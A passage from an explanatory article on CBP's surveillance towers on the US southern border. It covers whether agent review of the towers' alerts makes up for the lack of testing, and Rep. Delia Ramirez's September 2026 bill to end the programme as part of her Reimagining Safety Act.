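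An agent's decision is probably enough protection against sending a patrol after the wrong thing, but it can't show how well the towers work or whether anyone responds to their alerts. Testing and monitoring could show both, but those requirements are lost if the software is exempted because an agent makes the decision. CBP could meet the second group's main demands without having a second person review every alert, by measuring false alarms and missed detections at a sample of towers and publishing the results.

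### The proposal to end the programme

Delia Ramirez, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois who sits on the Homeland Security Committee, announced a bill in September 2026 that would end the tower programme on the southern border. The announcement came days after the investigation into deaths near the towers appeared. She cited the nearly 1,100 people who had died within range and said the towers "just don't work", according to Newsroom America.

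The deaths are a strong reason to investigate the towers, but they don't show that ending the programme would save lives, because no one has published a count of the rescues that began with a tower alert.

The towers are a small part of her bill, the Reimagining Safety Act, which would replace the Department of Homeland Security with a new Department of Community Safety and move customs, disaster relief and some other functions to other agencies. The advocacy groups Just Futures Law and Mijente helped shape the calls to end the tower programme. As announced, the plan covers only towers on the southern border, so it might not affect those on the Canadian border or most of the planned coastal ones.

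As of 23 September, her office had not released the text of the bill but said it would do so in the next few weeks. The bill has little chance of passing soon, since even some Democrats would rather reform the department than dismantle it. Three months before her announcement, Congress passed the law that gave CBP another $3.45 billion for border technology.
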